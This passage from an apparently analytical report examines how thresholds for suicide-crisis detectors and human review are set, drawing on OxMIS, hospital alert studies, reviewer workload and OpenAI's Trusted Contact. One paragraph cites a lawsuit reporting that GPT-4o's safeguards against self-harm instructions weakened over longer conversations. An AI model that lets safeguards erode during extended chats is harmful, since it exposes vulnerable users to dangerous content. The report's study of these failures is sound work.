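Researchers have also evaluated a 1% threshold for OxMIS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide within a year for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders or bipolar disorder. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues built the tool from 17 items, including age, previous self-harm and recent medication, and validated it on 16,387 Swedish patients (*The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, 2019). The 1% threshold flagged 4,182 of them, including 77 of the 139 who died by suicide. That is a sensitivity of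 55%, a specificity of 75% and a positive predictive value of about 2%.

Fazel and colleagues based the 1% threshold on earlier research in which 0.6% of patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders died by suicide within a year of diagnosis. A base rate doesn't measure whether treatment helps or how much it harms a patient who did not need it. By the formula, a 1% threshold is right only if the benefit of treating a real case is 99 times the harm of treating a false one. At that ratio, OxMIS would be useful, with a net benefit of 0.0022 per patient, compared with −0.0015 for treating everyone. After seeing the results, Fazel and colleagues left the threshold out of their public calculator, which shows only a probability.

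*Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues, 2022) uses an economic model to compare OxMIS at the 1% threshold with unaided clinical judgment in England. In the main analysis, the tool saved £599 per patient and added about 0.01 QALYs. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that clinicians put half of their patients in high-risk care without the tool and a quarter with it. High-risk care costs £1,615, so halving its use saves about £404 per patient, and a cheaper assessment saves the other £196. The health gain comes almost entirely from sparing patients the side effects of treatment, not from preventing suicides.

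Unlike Ross and colleagues, Botchway and colleagues quantified the harm of unnecessary care, as a loss of 0.05 QALYs over the year. They also assumed that high-risk care reduces the risk of suicide by 10%. If preventing a suicide adds, say, 20 QALYs, these figures give a rough threshold. A person who would otherwise die gains 10% of 20, minus the 0.05 lost to treatment, so *B* is 1.95. The break-even probability is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 1.95), or 2.5%, which is higher than both the 1% threshold and the share of flagged patients who died. If care reduced suicides by 25% instead, the break-even probability would be exactly 1%. The right threshold therefore depends as much on the effect of treatment as on the accuracy of the tool. The 0.05 came from research on how people view antipsychotic treatment, and may be too high for a patient who only gets extra appointments.

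### Whether over-flagging is always the safe error

Many designers prefer to set thresholds low, reasoning that a false alarm only makes a reviewer look again, while a missed crisis may end in a death. Keeman and Keeman make this argument for their AI judges, comparing the crisis flag to a smoke alarm that should sound too often rather than too rarely. If a false alarm leads only to a second look, avoiding even one missed crisis justifies the 15 extra flags that Anthropic's model raised when they compared it with a psychologist.

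The argument is sound up to a point, but if false alarms had almost no drawbacks, the best threshold would be zero, and reviewers would read everything. Nobody recommends that for a large service, because a second look takes time and exposes private writing to a stranger. The operator has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, and the result will depend on which response the alarm triggers.

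In *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* (2026), Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues trained a model on records of patients being treated for self-harm in 15 European countries. The model estimates whether a patient's record notes an earlier episode, which a busy clinician might not know about. Among 5,311 test cases, the model found 586 of the 725 documented histories at a threshold of 0.08 and raised 1,707 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.30 reduced the false alarms to 379, but the model then found only 283 histories.

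A flag is meant to prompt the clinician to ask one question, which takes about 30 seconds, so the 1,707 false alarms would take about 14 hours in total. If each one led to an hour-long psychiatric consultation instead, they would take 1,707 hours. Giustini and colleagues also distinguish asking from intervening, and conclude that staff should ask first. However, they justify the 0.08 threshold by weighing missed cases against unnecessary psychiatric consultations, which are a much worse error than unnecessary questions. If a flag leads only to a question, the hospital would have little need for a model, because staff could ask all 5,311 patients in about 44 hours.

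Over-flagging can increase the number of missed crises when reviewers have limited time. Suppose reviewers in the running example can read 5,000 cases a week. At the strict setting, they can read all 3,047 flagged cases, including 1,050 real crises. The loose setting, with its lower threshold, flags 1,450 real crises, but it flags 23,417 cases in total, so reviewers who take them in random order will reach only about 310 of those crises.

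Reading the highest scores first would avoid most of this loss, but the threshold would then depend on how many cases reviewers could get through. Limited reviewer capacity also led Stamatis and colleagues to tighten their rule for sending Ash conversations to psychologists, after only 276 cases. When capacity is short, the harm of a false alarm includes the reviewer time it takes from other people's cases.

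### Asking before acting

Besides escalating or doing nothing, an operator can have the chatbot ask what the person meant. The answer may move the probability well above or below the threshold.

Suppose the chatbot asks a direct question about suicidal thoughts, and that 80% of people in crisis say yes, compared with 5% of everyone else. The operator in the running example could ask this question of the 20,370 people whom only the loose setting flags. About 320 of the 400 people in crisis would say yes, along with about 1,000 of the others, so a yes would raise the probability of a crisis from 2% to about 24%, enough to pass even a 20% threshold. After a no, the probability would fall to about 0.4%, still above a 0.1% threshold for showing a banner.

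A question is useful only when the answer could change the decision. With these invented figures and a 20% threshold for the response, it could do so when the probability is between about 1.5% and 54%. The ambiguous message that scored 46 falls in this range, so the chatbot should ask the writer what "I just want it to be over" means before anyone considers a forceful response. Above 54%, even a denial would leave the probability over 20%, so asking would only cause delay. If someone says that an attempt is under way, the chatbot should direct them to emergency help at once.

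The calculation assumes that most people answer honestly, but Insel noted that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. If only 30% of people in crisis said yes, the probability that someone who said yes was in crisis would be about 11%, and 280 of the 400 people in crisis would say no. A denial should therefore not prevent a mild response, such as giving a helpline number. The question can also be unwelcome, especially to a novelist who is asked it repeatedly while writing fiction.

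*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that includes this step. A small classifier reads each message with the earlier conversation and flags possible danger to the user or others. A larger model then checks each flag and rules out figures of speech, academic discussion and past events with no sign of current risk. If it confirms the danger, the system gives the chatbot instructions for responding. When the signal is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask for clarification before escalating.

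On prompts from an NVIDIA safety dataset, the second check reduced the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. The improvement was much smaller on Reddit posts about mental health, where the false-alarm rate fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. The Reddit result is probably the better guide, because writing about distress is closer to the cases that are difficult to classify in practice.

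Areias and colleagues also ran 662 simulated conversations, some with the system and some without, and had psychologists judge whether the chatbot's response to risk was proportionate. With the system, the estimated probability of a proportionate response rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. The probability of overreacting rose slightly, to 5% and 8%. Under the psychologists' instructions, a chatbot overreacted if it treated a weak signal as a confirmed danger without asking.

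These results support the system as a whole, but Areias and colleagues did not test it without the questions, so the results do not show how much the questions contributed. An AI model played the users, and real people may be more evasive. Nearly all the researchers work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study. A better test would randomly assign ambiguous conversations to a question or an immediate helpline message, then compare how many people in each group disclosed a crisis or stopped writing.

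Meta's parent alerts, announced in 2026, instead notify parents when a teenager makes a few searches about suicide or self-harm in a short period. Meta accepted that some parents would be notified without real cause for concern, but worried that too many such notices would make parents take them less seriously. This is the same trade-off as in the formula, with the loss of parents' attention as part of *H*.

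If one useful notice justified ten needless ones, for example, the threshold would be about 9%. In the invented example used earlier, one sign gave a probability of 2.9% and two gave 37%, so this threshold would require two signs. But several searches in a few minutes may reflect one school assignment, in which case the second search adds little evidence. Outsiders cannot tell what threshold Meta's choice implies without knowing the exact rule and the share of notices that proved useful.

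It is also hard to clarify what a teenager meant through a search box. Meta has announced similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI, where the chatbot could ask before anyone notifies a parent. That could prevent an unnecessary alert about a teenager who was researching an essay, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction would have a strong reason to deny being at risk.

### Wrong scores and disputed values

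An operator can compare a score directly with *t* only if the scores are calibrated. Giustini and colleagues' model was well calibrated across all their test data but not within every country. Documented histories were much more common in Spain (41.5%) than in Sweden (3.0%), and the model underestimated the probability in Spain and slightly overestimated it in Sweden. If the same correction applied at every score, a predicted 8% would mean about 16% in Spain and 7% in Sweden. The Spanish figure comes from only 57 cases. However, prevalence would change much more if a detector moved from a crisis line to a general chatbot.

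Giustini and colleagues suggest recalibrating with 200 to 300 local cases, at least 50 of them positive. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a random sample would need about 33,000 users to include 50 in crisis. Checking only the cases the decision affects takes less work. An operator choosing between the strict and loose settings can have clinicians read a random sample of the cases that only the loose setting flags, then compare the share of real crises with *t*. If 10 of 500 are real crises, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.7%. That is precise enough to approve the loose setting for a banner and reject it for a welfare check, even if the scores can't be read as probabilities.

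Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue in *Pokorny's complaint* that risk assessment cannot be a practical basis for intervention, and that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. They cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group.

Whether the false-positive figure is acceptable depends on the response. If 3.7% of positive predictions are correct, there are 26 false alarms for every real case, which is acceptable when the benefit of responding to a real case is more than 26 times the harm of a false alarm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly argue that a low predictive value may not matter if the response is harmless and has other benefits. Fazel helped develop OxMIS and so has an interest in the outcome, but the reasoning is correct. The suicides in the low-risk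 group are a stronger objection, because a service that reserved good care for flagged patients would fail more than half of those who died. This objection supports giving everyone basic care and using scores only to decide who gets extra care.

*B* and *H* remain hard to measure. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no prospective impact study that had measured a suicide prediction model's effect on patients, and nobody has good figures for the harm of a mistaken notice or police visit. People will also disagree about how to weigh a frightened family against a missed crisis. But an operator may not need exact values to choose between two settings. Suppose that clinicians, parents and users think one useful notice is worth from 10 to 40 needless ones. The break-even probability is then between 2.4% and 9.1%, and the strict setting is better throughout that range. If some of them put the figure at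 100, the break-even probability would be about 1% and the loose setting would be better, so they would have to settle the disagreement before choosing.

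## Human reviewers and the steps between a flag and help

A flag rarely leads straight to one of the more forceful responses, although the break-even formula assumes it does. A reviewer first has to open the case and agree that it is serious, and then a relative, clinician or police officer has to act on the reviewer's message. Each step takes time, and people in crisis whom the detector found can still go without help if any step fails.

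### Review as a second test

A reviewer acts as a second detector that sees only the cases the software has flagged. Suppose that reviewers in the running example confirm 90% of the real crises they open and dismiss 95% of the false alarms (both figures are invented). At the loose setting, they would receive 1,450 real crises and 21,967 false alarms a week. They would pass on 1,305 of the crises and about 1,098 of the false alarms, which would raise the share of correct escalations from 6.2% to 54%, but they would also dismiss 145 real crises that the software had flagged. At the strict setting, they would pass on 945 crises and about 100 false alarms, and 90% of escalations would be correct.

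Overall sensitivity is the product of the two rates. At the loose setting, that is 0.967 × 0.90, or 87%. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can lower sensitivity but cannot raise it.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, but both rely on the same text. Both may mistake a first-person short story for a confession if nothing marks it as fiction. Reviewers will therefore probably dismiss a smaller share of false alarms in a flagged queue than in a mixed test set, so an operator should measure their accuracy on flagged cases. Review helps most when reviewers have information that the detector lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or the answer to a direct question.

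A review step also justifies a lower threshold for the detector, because a false flag then leads only to a second look. The break-even probability for a forceful response, such as a police visit, applies to the reviewer's decision instead. If that probability is 20%, reviewers should escalate a case only when they think at least one in five cases like it is real. A team that escalates every doubtful case to be safe loses most of the benefit of reviewing.

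### Moderators who are already in the conversation

At some services, a person talks to the user after a flag. Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, each with a trained moderator. An AI model flags messages that suggest suicidal thoughts, and the moderator then asks the user directly whether they want to die. If the user says yes, or will not commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours, the service takes them out of the chat and shows them a page of crisis lines and emergency contacts.

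*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analyses about 169,000 of these chats from 2024. All of its authors are current or former Supportiv employees. The model raised 27,337 flags, and moderators confirmed suicidal thoughts in 12,602 (46%) of them. Because moderators follow every chat as it happens, they also found 1,799 cases that the model had not flagged, which reviewers who opened only flagged chats would have missed. These made up one in eight of all confirmed cases.

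The reported sensitivity of 87.5% was measured against the moderators' judgments, so a crisis that both the model and the moderator missed counted as a true negative. Those judgments were also not independent of the model, because its flag came first in 81% of the cases with active suicidal thoughts. The reported sensitivity is therefore probably too high. At the same error rates on a general chatbot with a prevalence of 0.15%, only about 1.4% of flags would be correct, rather than 46%.

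When the model was the first to flag active suicidal thoughts, moderators began their questions an average of 71 seconds later. They sent crisis links an average of 245 seconds after their last question, partly because they and other users kept talking to the person. Together, these delays averaged more than five minutes, not counting the time between the first and last questions. The second delay had a standard deviation of 557 seconds, so some people must have waited far longer than the average.

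The study reports that moderators referred 5,472 users with active suicidal thoughts, or 1.21% of 449,946 visits. The service had 165,149 individual users, so moderators referred up to 3.3% of them, depending on how many people were referred more than once. The study did not follow anyone after the referral, so it does not show how many contacted a crisis line.

### How many reviewers a threshold requires

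Supportiv can put a moderator in every chat because each chat is small and its users have come for support. A company whose chatbot has a million weekly users can only afford to have people read what the software flags, so the threshold determines how many reviewers it needs. The table is based on an assumed five minutes per flag and a 40-hour week.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
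| Flags per week | 23,417 | 3,047 |
| Review time per week | 1,951 hours | 254 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | 49 | 6 or 7 |
| Review time per crisis flagged | 81 minutes | 15 minutes |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one would add about 1,700 hours of review a week, the work of 42 more staff, and flag 400 more crises. That is more than four hours of review for each extra crisis. This may well be a good use of staff time, but an operator should compare it with what those staff could do elsewhere, such as counselling on a crisis line.

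The table gives minimum team sizes because it assumes that each reviewer reads for 40 hours a week. Reviewers also need time for breaks, training and discussion of hard cases. At 30 hours of reading each, the teams would grow to 65 and 9. The service also has to cover nights and weekends. At the strict setting, an average of 18 flags arrive each hour and one reviewer can read 12, so two reviewers have to be on duty at all times. That coverage alone takes eight or nine full-time staff.

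Even two reviewers would fall behind at busy times. If flags arrived twice as fast for three hours in the late evening, about 37 cases would be waiting at the end, and the last of them would wait around an hour and a half. A team that looks large enough based on weekly averages can still be too slow on the busiest nights.

A manager who cannot hire more people could shorten each review, but rushed reviewers would probably repeat many of the detector's mistakes. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social platforms, often have to decide in about 10 to 30 seconds. At 30 seconds a flag, five people could handle the loose setting, but they would have time to read little more than the flagged message, so they would know hardly more than the detector did.

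### Repeat alerts and risks that clinicians already know

Health systems face the same staffing question. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) calculated how many alerts a suicide-risk model would have produced at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 4.3 million members. They applied the model to about 1.4 million mental-health visits from one year, without alerting clinicians. With the cut-off set to flag the top 5% of scores, the model identified 41% of the suicide attempts that followed within 90 days, and 6.4% of its alerts were correct.

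| Cut-off | Median daily alerts, all visits | Median daily alerts, first visits only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 162 | 2 |
| Top 1% | 14 | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 | 0 |

If each alert led to a half-hour assessment, the three cut-offs would require about 81, 7 and 2 hours of clinicians' time a day across the region. The median daily alert counts are lower than the percentile labels suggest, since 5% of visits would be roughly 270 each weekday. Kline-Simon and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the cut-offs came from the population other researchers used to build the model, where high scores may have been more common. A hospital that uses a percentile cut-off from elsewhere should count its own alerts before hiring staff to handle them.

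The last column shows how much of the workload came from repeats. The median patient had 11 visits in the year, and a patient who scores high in March will usually score high again in April. Counting only first visits reduces 162 alerts a day to 2. Alerting only on first visits would be too strict, because it would miss a patient who was well at the first visit and in danger by the sixth. A hospital could instead repeat an alert only if the score has risen since the last one or a set number of weeks has passed.

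Kline-Simon and colleagues also point out that the added work depends on how many of the flagged patients are already known by their clinicians to be at risk, but they did not measure this. If clinicians already knew about 120 of the 162 patients, nearly all of the benefit would come from the other 42 alerts, but staff would still have to open all 162. Positive predictive value does not account for this overlap, because an alert about a patient who is already in treatment for suicidal thoughts counts as correct. A hospital could find out how large the overlap is by asking clinicians which of their patients they are worried about before they see the score.

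### Alert fatigue

Repeated alerts also seem to make people less responsive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.27 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and diabetes tests, received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted 19% of them.

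Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no difference. At these rates, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more reminder per visit and 10% with two more.

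Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations of alert fatigue: that people have too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or that they respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Their results support the first explanation, because acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced. However, they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians may get used to some kinds of alert.

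The comparison was between clinicians, so it cannot prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. A suicide alert is also harder to ignore than a vaccine reminder. Still, removing repeated alerts is easy, and the evidence supports it more than redesigning an alert every few months to make it look new.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued may not reveal whether they disregard alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. An operator can learn more by checking how often reviewers confirm cases that clinicians have independently judged to be real crises.

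### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers can also miss crises even when they are trying hard to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching images overlook targets far more often when targets are rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This differs from alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts they have learned to distrust. The two can occur together because real crises are rare in a queue full of false alarms.

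Most of this research uses pictures, such as luggage X-rays, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found a similar effect with text. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock warn that when better automatic filters leave fewer attacks for people to find, people miss a larger share of those that remain.

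A crisis detector concentrates real crises in its reviewers' queue. About 6% of flagged cases are real at the loose setting and 34% at the strict one, compared with 0.15% of all users. Reviewers may be less accurate at the loose setting because a smaller share of the cases they see are real. If they missed 10% of the real crises in the strict queue and 20% in the loose one, they would confirm 945 crises at the strict setting and 1,160 at the loose one. The loose setting's advantage would then shrink from 400 people to 215, and it would disappear if the miss rate in the loose queue rose to about 35%.

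The effect is a bigger danger for audits that look for missed crises, because clinicians who read random unflagged conversations may see hundreds of ordinary ones for each real crisis. The rule of three assumes that they recognise every crisis they read. If they overlook 30%, finding none in 300 conversations puts the upper bound on the crisis rate at 1.4%, not 1%.

Unusual forms of a target may be especially easy to miss. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reads plain statements of distress all day could miss a teenager's coded one, even if crises are common in the queue.

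Many remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory, including making people wait before they answer. Mixing in test cases with known answers works better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. Airport security already does something similar by adding fictitious weapons to X-ray images.

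Further experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the extra targets work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help people find other targets that look similar. Test cases for crisis reviewers should therefore include slang, hints and dark jokes as well as explicit statements. If test cases made up one in 20 of the files reviewers opened, the strict setting would need about 13 more hours of review a week, and the operator would get a running estimate of how many real crises its reviewers miss. Having two people read each case would double the work, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for it as inconclusive.

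Boredom may be a large part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people during a similar letter search whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Shorter shifts and more varied work might therefore help crisis reviewers, though the experiment tested neither.

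### A pop-up or an icon

Many health systems don't have a separate review team, so the alert has to get the attention of a clinician who is about to see the patient for something else. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and a risk of 2% or more triggered an alert. That happened in 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. The clinician saw, at random, either a pop-up window that interrupted their work or a passive note in the patient's on-screen summary.

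| | Pop-up | Passive note |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

With the same model and threshold, the pop-up led to ten times as many decisions to assess patients as the passive note. In the previous year, clinicians in these clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with a similar predicted risk, so the passive note did not seem to help. Even with the pop-up, clinicians documented only about half of the assessments they had decided to do. They may have done the others without recording them, or not done them.

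The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after the visits, although the average predicted risk of more than 3% implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Assessments cannot explain the difference, since clinicians rarely did one in the passive group. Some attempts may have been treated elsewhere and so be missing from these records, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics. With no recorded attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the rate of recorded attempts, well below the 2% threshold.

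The trial also did not measure alert fatigue, although Walsh and colleagues discuss it as the main drawback of pop-ups. About 70 clinicians received 289 pop-ups over six months, roughly four each. A clinician who saw four a day might well stop reading them, so the 42% is not a sound basis for planning a system with a much lower threshold.

### Strain on reviewers

Research on human reviewers mostly concerns content moderators. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note that moderators who view streams of traumatic images have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Police officers and social workers can also develop such problems through exposure to other people's suffering.

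No study of people who review chatbots' crisis flags seems to have appeared yet. Their work is probably less shocking than watching violent videos, but they read about people who may die that night and often never learn what happened. Reviewers who have had suicidal thoughts or been bereaved may find the work especially hard.

A stricter threshold can add to this strain. A reviewer who reads 480 flags a week would see about 30 real crises at the loose setting and 165 at the strict one. The strict setting needs far fewer reviewers, but each of them spends much more of the week with people in serious distress. An operator that raises its threshold to save on staff should therefore spend some of the savings on shorter shifts and support for the remaining reviewers.

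### Trusted Contact and the loss at each step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature puts a user in touch with an adult they chose only if the user has enrolled, the software flags the conversation, a reviewer agrees with the flag, and the adult responds. OpenAI has not said how often it meets its one-hour target for reviews.

Invented rates show what this could mean for a person in crisis. Suppose that the detector works at the loose setting, reviewers confirm 80% of real crises within an hour, 5% of users have a contact, and 70% of contacts respond in time to help. The share of people in crisis whom a contact reaches is then

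0.967 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 ≈ 2.7%

In the running example, about 41 of the 1,500 people in crisis each week would hear from their contact. The table shows how that number would change if one or two of the rates were different.

| Change | Share reached | People reached per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 41 |
| Detector flags every crisis | 2.8% | 42 |
| Reviewers confirm 95% within an hour | 3.2% | 48 |
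| 90% of contacts respond | 3.5% | 52 |
| 10% of users enrol | 5.4% | 81 |
| Strict setting | 2.0% | 29 |
| Strict setting, and 10% of users enrol | 3.9% | 59 |

A perfect detector would help one more person a week, while doubling enrolment would help about 40 more. Because the rates multiply, the operator gains most by improving the rate with the most room to rise. Enrolment could in principle rise twentyfold. The strict setting with 10% enrolment also reaches more people than the loose setting with 5%, and reviewers would read about 305 flags a week instead of 1,171.

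Slow review can also matter more than the threshold. The strict setting would reach more people than the loose one if its team confirmed 80% of real crises within the hour and the loose setting's extra flags slowed review enough to bring that below 58%. The threshold matters more when the other steps lose few people. With 80% enrolment, moving from the strict setting to the loose one would reach about 180 more people a week, compared with about 11 at 5% enrolment. A helpline banner needs no enrolment or review, so the same move reaches all 400 of the extra people flagged.

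The real enrolment rate is unknown, but NPR reported in September 2026 that the feature was hard to find. Its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. When the reporter and a colleague asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, its first answer was that they might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest it in typed conversations to people who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

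That may be too late for many of them, since the contact has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that those who have never told anyone about these thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. If people in crisis were half as likely to enrol as other users, the number in the example would fall from 41 to about 20. An operator could offer enrolment when people open an account, as long as they can decline.

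Raising enrolment would create more work for reviewers. If 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users enrolled a contact, the strict setting would flag about 137,000 users a week, enough to occupy nearly 290 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so either far fewer people have enrolled or the company flags a much smaller share of users than the strict setting would. If it flags a smaller share because its threshold is higher, it may also be missing more crises.

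An operator can measure enrolment and review times from its own records, and it can add test cases to the reviewers' queue to estimate how many real crises they confirm. To find out whether contacts respond, it would have to ask them. It could send each contact a short message the next day asking whether they reached the person and whether the notice was warranted. Answers to the second question would also help show how often notices are false alarms.

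## How thresholds get tuned to the wrong measure

Because the benefit and harm of each response are hard to estimate, operators may instead choose the threshold that scores best on a standard performance measure. Any measure that combines missed crises and unnecessary interventions gives each a relative weight, and an operator who never works out that weighting accepts it unknowingly. Other common measures, such as the number of helpline messages shown, can improve without anyone in crisis getting more help.

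### Accuracy, F1 and Youden's index

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. In the running example, 1,500 of one million weekly users (0.15%) are in crisis. Software that never flagged anyone would classify the other 998,500 correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99.85%.

Machine-learning teams often use F1 instead, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of crises. Medical researchers often use Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The table shows these measures for the two settings in the running example and for software that flags nobody.

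| | Flag nobody | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **99.85%** | 99.76% | 97.80% |
| F1 | 0 | **0.46** | 0.12 |
| Youden's index | 0 | 0.70 | **0.94** |
| F1 on a test set that is half crises | 0 | 0.82 | **0.97** |

The best choice differs across the first three rows because the measures weigh missed crises against false alarms very differently. Under accuracy, a missed crisis counts the same as a false alarm. Youden's index uses the sum of the two error rates, so one missed crisis in 1,500 changes it as much as 666 false alarms among the 998,500 people not in crisis. Extra flags raise F1 only if the share that are correct is more than half the current F1. At the strict setting, that means at least 23% must be correct, or at most about three false alarms for each additional crisis caught. Only 2% of the loose setting's extra flags are correct.

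Neither formula has a term for the response, so if an exchange rate of 666 suits a banner, or a rate of three suits a forceful response such as a welfare check, it is by coincidence.

The rates also change with prevalence. On a crisis line where half of the people are in crisis, Youden's index would weight a missed crisis the same as one false alarm instead of 666. A change in prevalence can also reverse which setting has the higher F1, as the last row of the table shows. A team that chose the loose setting for its higher F1 on a balanced test set would find after launch that the strict setting's F1 was four times as high.

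### Area under the curve

Many papers summarise a detector by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen crisis case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing models, but it does not depend on the threshold, so it cannot help anyone set the threshold.

In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 602 Chinese patients aged 15 to 24 with depression, 30 of whom attempted suicide within 30 days of treatment. Their best model had an AUC of 0.84. The table shows how it performed at four thresholds among the 421 patients whose data they used to build it, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

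| Patients flagged | Attempts caught (of 21) | False alarms (of 400) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Top 10% | 9 | 33 | 21.4% |
| Top 21.5% | 16 | 75 | 17.6% |
| Top 50% | 19 | 192 | 9% |

A hospital could not tell from the AUC alone whether the system it was buying missed 19 attempts or two.

Youden's index was highest when the model flagged the top 21.5% of patients, but Sun and colleagues chose the top 10% because they wanted a group at much higher risk. Their choice avoided 42 false alarms but missed seven more attempts, which is six false alarms avoided for each additional missed attempt. That would be a poor exchange if the response were a phone call. They also report an attempt rate of 42.9% in the top 10%, but their table lists 42.9% as the sensitivity at that threshold and 21.4% as the positive predictive value. They probably mixed up the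 two, since the attempt rate among flagged patients in the separate test group was 20%.

AUC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 50,000 people a week, so a general chatbot needs a detector that performs well at lower rates. A model with a higher AUC can be worse at those rates if most of its advantage comes from thresholds that flag a third of all users.

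### Measures that can rise without more help

Sensitivity measured on a test set will be too high if the set consists mostly of short, plain statements. It still seems harder to misread, because in principle it does not depend on how many crises the set contains.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* describes a similar problem with tests of the chatbot's replies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint cites figures from the company's documentation for GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a 100% success rate in the self-harm instructions category when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in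 short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows.

An operator can raise the share of risky chats that show a helpline to 100% by putting a helpline number under every reply. The audit of Ash found a failure rate of only 0.38% partly because it counted showing any crisis resource as a success, whether or not anyone called.

The number of escalations is also a poor measure. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one would produce nearly eight times as many flags but catch only 38% more crises. The count can also rise because the service has more users or more of them are unwell.

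Complaints have the opposite bias. People who get an unwanted warning can complain, but someone whose crisis the software missed usually doesn't know that it missed anything. If 1% of people with an unnecessary escalation complained, the operator in the running example would get about 20 complaints a week at the strict setting and 220 at the loose one. The 400 additional crises missed at the strict setting might not lead to any complaints.

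Retention, the share of users who come back, has a similar problem. Suppose a company tests both settings on random halves of its users and keeps the one with higher retention. About 94% of the people flagged at the loose setting are not in crisis, so the result would mostly reflect how much the warnings annoyed them. For people in crisis, higher retention may even be a bad sign, because someone who stays up all night talking to the chatbot counts as a success, while someone who closes the app because a friend has come over counts as a loss.

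### Goodhart's law and the people who stop disclosing

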